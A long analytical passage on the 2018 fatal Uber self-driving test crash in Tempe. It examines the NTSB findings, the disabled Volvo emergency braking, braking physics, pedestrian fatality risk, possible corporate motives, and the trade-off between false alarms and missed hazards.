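The NTSB said only that the braking rule increased the risks of testing, not that it contributed to the crash. It did say that ATG's failure to deal with automation complacency contributed to the crash. Automation complacency is the tendency of people to stop paying attention when a machine rarely fails. The NTSB also left the braking rule out of its statement of probable cause, although it included ATG's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures".

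Templeton thought the Board was right not to name the technical failures as causes. Every prototype has flaws that would lead to a crash if its safety driver were negligent, he argued, so blaming those flaws would mean blaming this whole way of testing. In the comments on his earlier post, a reader called Anthony took the opposite view, that a car its own developers don't trust to brake in an emergency is probably not ready to drive itself on public roads. Templeton answered that other teams had tested cars with similar flaws and managed the risk with better safety drivers.

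The Board's next finding is closer to Templeton's position but also places a heavier burden on the developer. The Board found that the danger posed by a test system's limitations depends on the other layers of protection around it. Uber's car would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, so those layers had to work before the software recognised an emergency or in the second that followed. In Tempe, the two possible layers were the safety driver and Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control.

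## What braking would have changed, and Volvo's disabled system

The Volvo XC90 came from the factory with its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which warns the driver when a collision looks likely and brakes by itself if the driver does not respond. The version in Uber's car could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as other vehicles. City Safety worked when a person drove the car, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving, including during the crash on Mill Avenue.

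Later tests by Volvo, a British test centre and ATG itself suggest that with City Safety on, the car would probably have missed Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed. City Safety would also have reacted slightly sooner than Uber's software, which recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The logged speeds show that hard braking even then would have made the collision far less violent.

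### Why City Safety was off

Volvo had given ATG access to the car's driver-assistance functions so that these would switch off automatically when the ADS took over. The airbags and seat belt tensioners stayed on. According to the NTSB, both companies considered City Safety and the ADS incompatible for two technical reasons.

One reason for disabling Volvo's system was radar interference. ATG had fitted radars that used the same frequencies as Volvo's. The companies thought it very likely that one system would misinterpret the other's signals. For example, a Volvo radar might pick up a wave from an Uber radar, treat it as an echo, and calculate the distance to an object that was not there.

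The other problem was that Volvo had not designed the brake module, which carries out braking commands, to rank commands from two sources. If Uber's software had commanded gentle slowing before a turn while City Safety commanded an emergency stop, the module would have had no rule for which command took priority.

ATG gave a different reason for its one-second hold on braking. It was worried about false alarms from ADS mistakes, and would have been even if the car had come without City Safety. The reasons overlap somewhat, because a misread radar signal can itself cause a false alarm. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* treats the hold and the disabling of City Safety separately, and mentions false alarms only in connection with the hold.

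Many accounts treat the two systems as one. For example, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* states that Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and that "the Volvo system" decided 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. The quoted reason comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, where it refers to Uber's own software. The system that recognised the emergency was also Uber's, since Volvo's was off.

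The NTSB's reports contain no evidence that Uber turned off a working safety device because it braked too often, as the merged version suggests. If the companies' explanation is right, only the restrictions on Uber's own software can support the claim that fear of false alarms leads designers to switch safeguards off. City Safety illustrates a different problem, in which a developer adds a new system to a car and loses an old one because the two conflict.

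The explanation comes from two companies with an interest in the outcome, but their later changes make it more credible. ATG moved its radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking. When ATG returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, City Safety's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on while the ADS was driving.

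Both obstacles were real, but ATG solved them within nine months of the crash while also making many other changes. The NTSB accepted that "technical complexities" led to the decision to turn off City Safety. It criticized ATG for not replacing all of the system's functions, which removed a layer of protection and made testing on public roads riskier. The Board also noted that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than City Safety.

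### How City Safety might have performed

Volvo simulated the crash for the investigation. It used the car's known position and speed and created 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, varying her walking speed and crossing angle. It based the variations on the forward-facing video, and the path recorded by Uber's sensors fell within the range of angles.

In the simulation, City Safety identified at 50 metres that she was on a collision course, once she was fully within both the radar's range and the camera's field of view. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. If the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

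The car could have avoided her without stopping completely. Braking would have delayed its arrival, giving her more time to walk out of its path. A delay of half a second may be enough for someone crossing the road.

City Safety would also have warned the driver earlier than Uber's software did, 2.5 seconds before impact instead of 0.2. At that point, the ADS was predicting that Herzberg would travel along the left lane. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact and needed roughly 22 metres to stop from 44.6 mph with the brakes fully applied. To stop in time, a driver who heard the warning would have had about 1.3 seconds to react and brake hard.

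Seventeen out of 20 does not mean an 85 per cent chance of survival, because the 20 versions covered different ways Herzberg might have walked and Volvo did not weight them by likelihood. In all of them, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In reality, she looked over her right shoulder towards the car about a second before impact, and nobody knows how she would have reacted if it had been braking hard.

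A bigger weakness is that Volvo assumed its sensors would work perfectly. The crash involved a person in a dark coat pushing a bicycle at night. A camera could be slow to detect someone in those conditions, and a delay of a few tenths of a second would have mattered a great deal.

City Safety's stated limits raise another doubt. According to the NTSB, it could respond to pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph and could slow the car by up to 28 mph to avoid or soften a collision. When the simulated braking began, the real car was travelling at about 43.6 mph, just above the speed limit for pedestrian detection to trigger a response. Slowing to under 10 mph would take a reduction of more than 33 mph, well beyond the stated 28 mph. The final report does not explain the mismatch. The braking is physically plausible, since it requires an average deceleration of about 7 m/s² and the car could manage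 more than 9. The stated limits may be conservative.

Thatcham Research, a vehicle research centre in the United Kingdom, ran a similar test on a closed course with a real car, a standard XC90 of the same model year. The car drove at the speed of Uber's car towards a motorised dummy that was crossing the road with a bicycle. City Safety either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. This is stronger evidence than a simulation with perfect sensors, because the car had to detect the unusual shape of a person with a bicycle. But the NTSB's summary of the test does not include the impact speeds or how often the car avoided the dummy altogether.

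The NTSB also looked at results from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Euro NCAP had last tested an XC90 before introducing its tests of automatic braking for pedestrians, so the investigators used its results for the 2017 Volvo S90, a saloon with the same generation of safety technology. The S90 avoided hitting an adult running from the far side of the road or walking from the near side at speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph). It avoided hitting a child running out from behind parked vehicles at up to 40 km/h, and reduced the force of that collision at up to 60 km/h.

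Herzberg also came from the far side, but she was walking, which gives a car more time to respond than a running adult does. But Uber's car was going 43 mph, about 6 mph faster than the fastest of these tests, so it had about a third more energy to lose than it would have had at 37 mph. Volvo Cars' *Volvo S90 and V90 achieve top AEB Pedestrian safety ratings* says every test scenario would end in a fatal collision if the system did not intervene. The tests are therefore demanding, but carmakers know them in advance, and none includes a pushed bicycle.

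Results from ordinary traffic are more modest. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) cites a theoretical assessment by Haus and colleagues (2019), which estimated that high-performing pedestrian braking systems could reduce deaths by 84 to 87 per cent. It also cites a study of real crashes by Cicchino (2022), which found that vehicles with pedestrian braking had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes than vehicles without it. The first figure measures deaths and the second measures crashes, and a system can save a life by slowing the car without preventing the crash. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about any result that depends on ideal sensors.

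The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, criticised Uber in August 2018 for turning City Safety off. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, the IIHS's chief research officer, thought the system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and that Herzberg might have survived. The later tests support him on both points, but they cannot establish that she would have survived.

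### What ATG's rerun tested

ATG ran its own simulation at the NTSB's request. It fed the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software, which included changes to path prediction and emergency braking. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. The simulated car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

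This tests the new prediction software much more than the new braking rules, because even the old software could have stopped the car without emergency braking, given four seconds' warning.

ATG had also spent six months studying this crash, so it knew what it was testing for. Success in this one case does not show how the software would handle a different pedestrian on a different road. The NTSB reported the result as ATG's own account.

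### Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact

None of these tests shows what would have happened if the ADS had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency. The NTSB did not publish a calculation of this, so the figures below are estimates based on its speed log, not the investigators' findings.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22.3 metres (73 feet) from the point of impact. It covered about 18.7 metres of that distance during the one-second hold, as it slowed to 40.5 mph, and another 3.6 metres in the last 0.2 seconds.

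For steady braking, the speed *v* after a distance *d* is given by:

*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

Here *v*₀ is the starting speed and *a* is the deceleration. At 7 m/s², the maximum ATG allowed, *v*² is 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 60. The car would have reached Herzberg's position at about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph.

With its brakes fully applied, the Volvo could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². Setting *v* to zero gives a stopping distance of *v*₀²/2*a*, or 20.7 metres, so the car would have stopped about 1.6 metres (five feet) short of her. The car was covering 1.9 metres every tenth of a second, so an error of 0.1 seconds in the log's timing would erase that margin. Brakes also take time to build up pressure. If they had done nothing for the first 0.2 seconds and then worked fully, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph.

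ATG's limit on jerk makes the calculation less favourable, because braking then has to build up gradually. If it starts from zero and grows at a constant rate *j*, the speed and distance after a time *t* are:

*v* = *v*₀ − ½*jt*²

*d* = *v*₀*t* − ⅙*jt*³

With *j* at 5 m/s³, the car covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.24 seconds. Its deceleration reaches only 6.2 m/s² in that time and averages half that, so the car arrives at about 35 mph. The car was already slowing at around 1.2 m/s² for its planned turn. If the software had added to that braking instead of starting from zero, the car would have arrived at about 30 mph.

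After the crash, ATG raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. At that rate, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. With the same maximum deceleration, the car would have reached the point of impact at 22 or 23 mph.

The table compares these results. The last column shows how much later the car would have reached the point of impact than it did.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact | Delay in reaching it |
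|---|---:|---:|
| As on the night | 39 mph | None |
| Builds at 5 m/s³ to at most 7 m/s² | 30 to 35 mph | Up to 0.1 s |
| Builds at 20 m/s³ to at most 7 m/s² | 22 to 23 mph | About 0.3 s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | 0.4 s |
| 0.92 g after 0.2 seconds | 14 mph | 0.4 s |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops about 5 feet short | Does not reach it |

Herzberg was walking at a little under 6 feet per second, so a delay of 0.4 seconds would have let her move about two and a half feet further. The damage to the Volvo was slightly to the passenger side of centre, so those extra feet would have brought her close to the car's right-hand edge, though perhaps not clear of it. In the cases with the hardest braking, the car might have struck her a glancing blow or even missed her.

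In an early estimate published by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, Todd Humphreys estimated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the 1.3 seconds given by the preliminary report. That matches steady braking for exactly 1.3 seconds at 6.5 m/s², the report's emergency threshold. But a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance, so it has more time to slow down. Over the distance actually available, the same deceleration would have reduced the speed to about 17 mph.

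Removing only the one-second wait would have done little, because the ban on mitigation braking would still have applied. If ATG had also lifted that ban but kept the jerk limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more. Without the jerk limit, the same maximum deceleration would have cut the impact speed to 17 mph.

With so little time left, the limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered about as much as the wait before it could begin. The wait has become the best-known part of the design, perhaps because it is the easiest to picture. Before it resumed testing, ATG changed both the limit and the wait, along with the ban on braking merely to soften a crash.

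Braking earlier would have helped even more than braking harder. In Volvo's simulation, City Safety began braking when the car was about 26 metres from the pedestrian, 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Full braking at 0.92 g from that point would have stopped the car about four feet short, even if the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond. With the same lag, full braking from when Uber's software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have ended in a 14 mph collision.

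### From impact speed to the risk of death

Even a drop in impact speed from 39 to 35 mph matters, because the risk of death rises steeply in this range. Monfort and Mueller, researchers at the IIHS, estimated that risk from 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Most of the crashes happened in Michigan between 2015 and 2022, and the rest in California, New Jersey and Texas in 2022. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so the researchers weighted their data to match the national pattern of injuries.

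They put the risk of death at 10 per cent at 31.3 mph, 25 per cent at 36.8 mph and 50 per cent at 42.3 mph. A simple formula reproduces these points closely, where *v* is the impact speed in mph:

risk of death = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.2(*v* − 42.3)))

The formula gives a risk of about 34 per cent at 39 mph, about 19 per cent at 35 mph, 8 per cent at 30 mph, about 2 per cent at 22 or 23 mph, and less than 1 per cent at 17 mph. The figure for 35 mph is the same as in IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024).

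By this measure, braking under the old jerk limit would still have cut the risk of death by nearly half at 35 mph and by about three-quarters at 30 mph. The higher jerk limit would have removed most of the remaining risk. These reductions are the best argument against ATG's ban on mitigation braking.

The direction of the effect is much more certain than the exact percentages. Monfort and Mueller found that each extra kilometre per hour multiplied the odds of death by 1.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.20. Across that interval, an extra 10 km/h (about 6 mph) multiplies the odds by between 2.4 and 6.2.

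An older American study, Tefft (2013), used crashes from the 1990s and estimated the risk at 25 per cent at 32.5 mph and 50 per cent at 40.6 mph, which implies around 45 per cent at 39 mph and 32 per cent at 35 mph. In German data, the risk at 35 mph was only about 10 per cent, possibly because cars in Germany tend to have lower front ends. The three estimates for 35 mph range from 10 to 32 per cent.

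Monfort and Mueller's full model also includes the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the front edge of the hood. Herzberg's age, 49, raises her estimated risk slightly, and her sex lowers it by almost as much. Hood height could matter more. At 39 mph, the model gives a risk of about 24 per cent for a car of median height and 61 per cent for a median pickup truck. The XC90 is an SUV, so it probably falls between them. But the effect of hood height on deaths was not statistically significant, so this range is only rough.

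The curve may also fit Herzberg's case poorly because it describes pedestrians in general. About two-thirds of them would survive an impact at 39 mph, but she died. The impact pushed her under the car, which carried her along, and she came to rest 75 feet up the road. Something about this collision made it worse than average for its speed, and the same might have been true at a lower speed.

One way to allow for this is to assume that a collision that kills at one speed would also have killed at any higher speed. Her chance of dying in a slower impact is then the general risk at that speed divided by the general risk at 39 mph. This gives about 55 per cent at 35 mph, instead of 19 per cent. The chance falls to a little under 25 per cent at 30 mph, about 5 per cent at 22 or 23 mph, and about 2 per cent at 17 mph.

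## Why Uber chose to suppress braking

ATG told investigators that it suppressed emergency braking because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. In November 2018, Julie Bort of Business Insider reported another possible reason, based on interviews with seven current and former ATG employees and on internal emails and meeting notes. Her sources said the unit was anxious to give Uber's new chief executive a smooth ride, and they thought it might have limited braking partly to please him.

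ATG's worry about false alarms is well established, but the claim about the chief executive relies mainly on accounts from unnamed employees and the timing of two internal documents.

### ATG's answer to the NTSB

According to the NTSB, ATG said it had introduced the one-second hold because false alarms would cause the car to make "unnecessary extreme maneuvers", in the investigators' paraphrase. ATG gave this explanation after the death, as a party to the investigation, so it had an interest in making the rule look like a sensible precaution.

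Even by this explanation, ATG was testing at 45 mph with software it did not trust to tell a real emergency from a false one. Its conduct after the crash also fits the explanation. ATG first shortened the hold to less than a second and tested the effect, rather than removing the hold all at once. It then reported that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased at its new top speed of 25 mph. Engineers who had added the hold to deal with false alarms would be expected to check this.

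Several employees also told Business Insider about false alarms, saying the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for physical obstacles. One engineer said it would classify the shadows as moving objects, and the car would then stop or call for remote assistance. Another former engineer said the problem came up for weeks at the meetings where managers decided what to fix first. Uber denied that its cars stopped for shadows and said they stopped for actual branches in the road. That denial covers only shadows, and ATG's statement to the NTSB makes sense only if the company expected some false alarms.

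ATG's answer doesn't explain why a needless hard stop mattered so much. The concern could have been a crash with the car behind or just an unpleasant ride. Two documents from November 2017 bear on this question.

### A target for smoothness, then an email about braking

The first was a "product requirement document" in which a member of ATG's product team asked engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration.

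Uber had been counting bad experiences since at least March 2017, before it needed to impress a new chief executive. CityLab (2018) reports that the company defined them as incidents in which a car "brakes too hard, jerks forcefully", or does something else that might startle passengers. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* cites an Uber performance report for one week that month, when the cars averaged one bad experience every two miles on Scottsdale Road, a 24-mile test route in Arizona. At that rate, one lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe loop would have included five or six. The software had probably improved by November, but a developer told Business Insider that one per ride was still "an awfully high bar to meet". Because hard braking counted as a bad experience, a car that could not brake hard would score better, whatever the reason for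 the restriction.

Two days after the product document went out, several ATG engineers wrote in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to make emergency decisions, such as slamming on the brakes or swerving hard. They gave safety as their reason, writing that emergency actions have "real-world risk" if the safety driver does not take over in time and other drivers are not attentive. They concluded that it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions" when the car was driving itself. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

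Business Insider quotes only one sentence of the email, but the email is probably genuine. It refers to suppressing plans, and the article appeared a year before the NTSB published its description of "action suppression". At the time, the agency had said only that emergency braking was "not enabled". The engineers' decision to restore some swerving but not hard braking also fits a rule that blocked the brakes while the software searched for a way around an obstacle.

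The article's dates are less consistent. It dates the product document to a month after the new chief executive arrived, but says elsewhere that he took over in the summer. It also does not explain how the November decision became the rule in force in March. The quoted sentence does not mention a one-second limit, a maximum deceleration or a ban on braking merely to soften a crash.

### The assumption that the driver would already have braked

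The engineers argued that the car would be safer without automatic emergency braking. If it braked hard for a false alarm, an inattentive driver behind might run into it before the safety driver could intervene. If the hazard was real, the safety driver "would have already taken over", according to Business Insider's summary of the engineers' reasoning, so automatic braking would add little.

ATG's test cars faced a real risk of being hit from behind. ATG's records, which the NTSB summarised, list 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. The test car struck something in only two, a bent bicycle-lane post and a parked car, and in the second case the safety driver had already taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.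 The NTSB does not say how many of the rear-end crashes followed hard braking, and some of the 37 incidents may have happened after the email. But ATG's engineers could see from their own fleet that other drivers often ran into its cars and that the cars had not hit a pedestrian.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, agreed that frequent hard braking is somewhat dangerous because people follow too closely. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, he suggested the narrower remedy of making the car's response depend on the traffic behind it. The car could brake even for doubtful obstacles unless someone was following closely, in which case it could brake less hard and only when it had high confidence that the obstacle was real. ATG's rule held back braking even on an empty road, although Uber's cars had two rear-facing radars that provided at least some of the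 information Templeton's rule would need.

The assumption that the safety driver would catch every real hazard is harder to defend. The quoted sentence does not state it, but the argument fails without it. If the driver sometimes misses a hazard, turning off the car's emergency braking removes the only protection left. Without this assumption, the engineers would have had to weigh the collisions caused by turning off the braking against the rear-end crashes prevented.

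One reason to doubt Uber's reasoning is that it worried the safety driver might not take over in time when the car braked for nothing, yet relied on the same person to act in time when the hazard was real. The choice is partly defensible because a needless stop comes without warning and gives the driver only a moment to cancel it, whereas a pedestrian may be visible for several seconds. A watchful driver could well be more reliable than the software when a hazard develops slowly.

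But emergency braking is also meant for hazards that appear suddenly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind something. The driver may then have no more time than the software, and people usually react more slowly than computers.

Relying on the driver might also explain the ban on mitigation braking. Engineers who assume the driver is watching could take a second of inaction as confirmation that there is nothing to brake for, rather than as a sign that the driver is distracted and the car should brake. This is speculation, and it fits only part of the rule, because the software would still brake after the hold if it could prevent the collision within its limits.

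### Pressure to show progress

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and considered closing its self-driving unit, ATG, which was losing money. Sources told Business Insider that ATG was spending $600 million a year, and others had put the figure closer to $1 billion. ATG's leaders planned to give Khosrowshahi a ride, which staff called "Dara's ride", around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. Employees said the leaders feared for the project and their own jobs. Directors earned around $1 million a year, including bonuses and stock options, and senior engineers earned more than $400,000.

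The New York Times reported the planned ride days after the crash, before Business Insider did. Boing Boing (2018) quotes the Times passage, according to which the Arizona team saw Khosrowshahi's visit as a critical chance to show its progress. Autofile's *Uber had issues prior to crash* (2018), a near-reprint of the Times report, adds that the unit was also under pressure to launch a driverless service by the end of the year. According to Business Insider, the crash prevented the ride.

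It is less clear how long the threat of closure lasted. The Times reported in March 2018 that Khosrowshahi had come to see self-driving cars as important to Uber's long-term prospects. ABC15, citing a later Times report, attributes his change of mind to a spring 2018 visit to Pittsburgh, where the unit's progress impressed him. If that date is right, he still had doubts when the engineers sent their email the previous November.

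The Times also obtained 100 pages of company documents showing how far the cars were from driving without help. Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that they had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles. In March 2018, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California the year before. The comparison is rough because the two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently.

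These figures are consistent with both explanations of the braking rule. Drivers had to step in about every dozen miles, so the team had good reason to distrust the software with emergency braking and to worry about how the car would behave with the chief executive on board.

ATG's measures of success added to the pressure. Business Insider reported in December 2018, citing internal documents and about half a dozen employees, that ATG head Eric Meyhofer wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive numbers, such as miles driven. Uber acknowledged in its November 2018 safety report that some of ATG's earlier measures had created "perverse incentives". If managers judge a system by how far it drives without help, staff may hesitate to take control even when they should, which is a particular problem when the braking rule relies on them to do so.

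Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. A former engineer told Business Insider that "everything that drives bad behaviors was the bonus structure". Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had recently ended them. According to the NTSB, ATG based safety drivers' bonuses on professionalism, collaboration and initiative instead, so the bonuses did not directly reward them for leaving the software in control.

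### Robbie Miller's warning

Most of the criticism of ATG was anonymous. One exception was an email that Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the unit's testing programme, sent to the head of the division and other executives and lawyers days before the crash. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Miller wrote that the unit needed to work on "a culture rooted in safety" and that its cars were routinely in accidents. The Information published the warning in December 2018, after checking its claims with current and former employees.

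Sherman (2018) quotes Miller as saying that a car was "damaged nearly every other day" in February 2018, which would mean about 14 cases that month, and that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". ATG's records for the NTSB average only about two crashes or incidents a month, but they cover only cars in self-driving mode. Miller may also have counted damage that happened while people were driving.

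The email is strong evidence that senior managers received a safety warning before Herzberg died. It is much weaker evidence about braking, because the quoted passages are about collisions and workplace culture, not the decision to suppress emergency manoeuvres. The warning also came about four months after that decision, so it cannot explain the engineers' reasons.

Business Insider describes an email sent to Meyhofer in the last days before the crash, in which a lead safety driver complained about mismanagement and working conditions. Miller had a different job, so this was probably a separate warning.

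### Did the demonstration shape the rule?

The best evidence for a link is that the product document and the engineers' email were two days apart. Sources also told Business Insider that engineers were under pressure to "tune" the car for a smoother ride. Because the software was immature, this meant not letting the car respond to everything it detected, real or not. Some engineers who had been working on safety problems were aghast at the new emphasis on passenger comfort.

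But two days is a short time to receive a new target, decide to remove a safety function and announce the change, so the engineers may already have been discussing it. Their email gives a different reason. The idea that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother came from an employee who spoke to the reporter, not from the quoted sentence. Business Insider says only that a wish to please the boss "may have" been part of the motive.

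The document's limit of one bad experience per ride also applied to the year-end demonstration, not to Khosrowshahi's ride in April, though many retellings combine the two. The link between the limit and his ride comes from employees' accounts of what their leaders wanted.

Passenger comfort is an unlikely reason for the rule unless ATG was thinking of future rides, such as the planned demonstrations. The NTSB reports that ATG stopped carrying passengers in its self-driving cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development, so a sudden stop after that would usually have startled only the safety driver.

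No published document shows a manager asking the engineers to limit braking for a demonstration, or the engineers giving that as their reason. The NTSB did not mention a demonstration in its findings either. It blamed poor risk assessment and an inadequate safety culture, which could have produced the same rule without any pressure to impress Khosrowshahi.

The two motives could also have worked together. An engineer who sincerely worried about rear-end crashes might have examined the assumption about the safety driver less closely because the same change would help meet the smoothness target. People seldom write down why they found an argument convincing, so this would be hard to prove even with the full email.

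Uber's public replies did not settle the matter. In Business Insider's first article, the company disputed the claim about shadows and said few people had received milestone bonuses, but the article reports no denial of the product document or the engineers' email. Uber also said it had reviewed its safety procedures and would resume road testing only after making key improvements and receiving permission from Pennsylvania. It gave The Information an identical statement in response to Miller's warning. At a staff meeting the following week, an anonymous question about whether there was "any truth" in the investigation received more than 130 votes. Business Insider reported that Khosrowshahi and Meyhofer spent several minutes answering it. In December, Meyhofer acknowledged past "missteps" in an emailed statement.

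An engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer offered a milder explanation, that the unit's real problem was poor communication. One team would not know that another had disabled a feature, that a feature had failed on the test track, or that drivers were reporting poor performance. In this engineer's account, the teams together made the system unsafe without anyone choosing to trade safety for comfort.

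The order of events fits this account. In September and October 2017, ATG cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Weeks later, its engineers made the car rely entirely on the remaining employee in an emergency. Either decision might have looked reasonable to a team that did not know about the other. At the time, ATG had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for operational safety. The head of operations was responsible for operational safety but had no experience in safety management.

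## The trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards

ATG's engineers argued that the car would be safer if it left hard braking to the person in the driver's seat. Whether they were right depends on how often the software's alarms were real, how harmful a needless stop is compared with a missed hazard, and how often the driver would step in.

### Why most alarms are false

Real emergencies are rare, so most alarms are false even when the software is very accurate. In an invented example, a self-driving car meets one real emergency every 50,000 miles and always detects it, but raises a false alarm every 50 miles. Over 50,000 miles, it raises 1,001 alarms, and only one is real.

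This imaginary software is not bad. At 45 mph, 50 miles takes about 67 minutes. If the software checks the road ten times a second, it makes 40,000 checks in that time and gets one wrong. The trouble lies in the base rate, which is how common real emergencies are to begin with. If *r* is the number of real emergencies per mile, *h* the share of them that the software detects, and *f* the number of false alarms per mile, then:

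share of alarms that are real = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*)

Because *f* is much larger than *r* here, *f* mostly determines the result. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could raise only one false alarm every 50,000 miles, or one per 40 million checks.

ATG's cars had driven about 560,000 miles on the Tempe loop. Over that distance, a fleet with the invented rates would meet 11 real emergencies and raise more than 11,000 false alarms. Its engineers would hear about needless stops every day and might go months without hearing of a real emergency. The NTSB's reports do not give either rate for ATG's own software.

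### When to brake

A low chance that an alarm is real does not mean the car should ignore it. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *F* the cost of a false stop and *M* the cost of a missed hazard, both in the same unit. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because the stop does harm only when the alarm is false. If the car does not brake, the expected cost is *pM*. Braking is the better choice when

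*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false stop and a missed hazard are equally bad, the car should brake when the hazard is more likely real than not. If a missed hazard is 10,000 times as bad, the car should brake when the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 1 in 10,001. It should therefore brake for an alarm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If *F* is the harm from one false stop, the car's 1,000 false stops in 50,000 miles would do 1,000*F* of harm, while never braking would do 10,000*F*.

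Strictly, *M* is the harm that braking would prevent, which may be less than the full harm of the collision. It can still be large when the car cannot stop in time. In Tempe, immediate braking at ATG's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 to 17 mph and removed most of the risk of death. ATG's ban on mitigation braking in effect set *M* to zero for every collision that the car could not avoid completely.

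### Confidence in the safety driver

A safety driver changes the calculation because a hazard that the software ignores does no harm if the driver deals with it. If the driver catches 99.9 per cent of real hazards, only one in 1,000 ends in a collision, and the expected harm from not braking for a real hazard falls from 10,000*F* to 10*F*. The threshold for braking then rises to 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. An alarm with a 0.1 per cent chance of being real is far below that, so the car should not brake.

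The next table repeats the calculation for other drivers. The alarm has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being real in every row.

| Real hazards the driver catches | Expected cost of not braking for a real hazard | Threshold for braking | Should the car brake? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 10,000*F* | 0.01% | Yes |
| 50% | 5,000*F* | 0.02% | Yes |
| 90% | 1,000*F* | 0.1% | Makes no difference |
| 99% | 100*F* | 1% | No |
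| 99.9% | 10*F* | 9% | No |

The software, the road and the two kinds of harm are the same in every row of the table, so the answer depends only on how far the designer trusts the driver. With these numbers, it changes at 90 per cent. In their email of November 2017, the engineers reportedly assumed that the driver would already have taken over, which corresponds to a row near the bottom of the table.

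Overestimating the driver also does more harm than underestimating them. Suppose designers assume the driver catches 99.9 per cent of hazards and the true figure is 50 per cent. Holding back the brakes then does 5,000*F* of harm every 50,000 miles, when braking would have done 1,000*F*, so the error adds 4,000*F*. If they assume 50 per cent and the true figure is 99.9 per cent, the car brakes needlessly and does 1,000*F* of harm instead of 10*F*, so the error adds 990*F*.

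ATG could not have measured the driver's true failure rate on the road. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At one real emergency every 50,000 miles, that means 150 million miles. Even showing that drivers catch at least 90 per cent of emergencies would take about 30 without a miss, or 1.5 million miles. Testers can stage emergencies more often on a test track, but drivers there expect them.

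An average also hides changes from moment to moment. A driver may catch nearly every hazard while watching the road and almost none while looking at a phone. If the car could detect when the driver looked away, it could apply the first row of the table at those times. ATG's cars had a camera pointed at the driver, but managers used it for occasional checks.

### Waiting as a filter

A designer can have the car wait and check again before deciding whether to brake, as ATG did with its one-second hold. The longer an alarm persists, the more likely it is to be real. But a car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres every second, so waiting leaves it less distance in which to slow down.

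The next table extends the invented example by assuming that half of the remaining false alarms disappear every tenth of a second. In the last column, which uses the distances from Tempe, the car recognises a hazard 22.3 metres ahead, keeps travelling at 43 mph while it waits, and then immediately brakes at 7 m/s².

| Wait (seconds) | Distance covered (metres) | False alarms left out of 1,000 | Chance that the alarm is real | Speed on reaching the obstacle (mph) |
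|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 500 | 0.2% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 125 | 0.8% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 31 | 3% | 31 |
| 1.0 | 19.3 | 1 | 50% | 41 |

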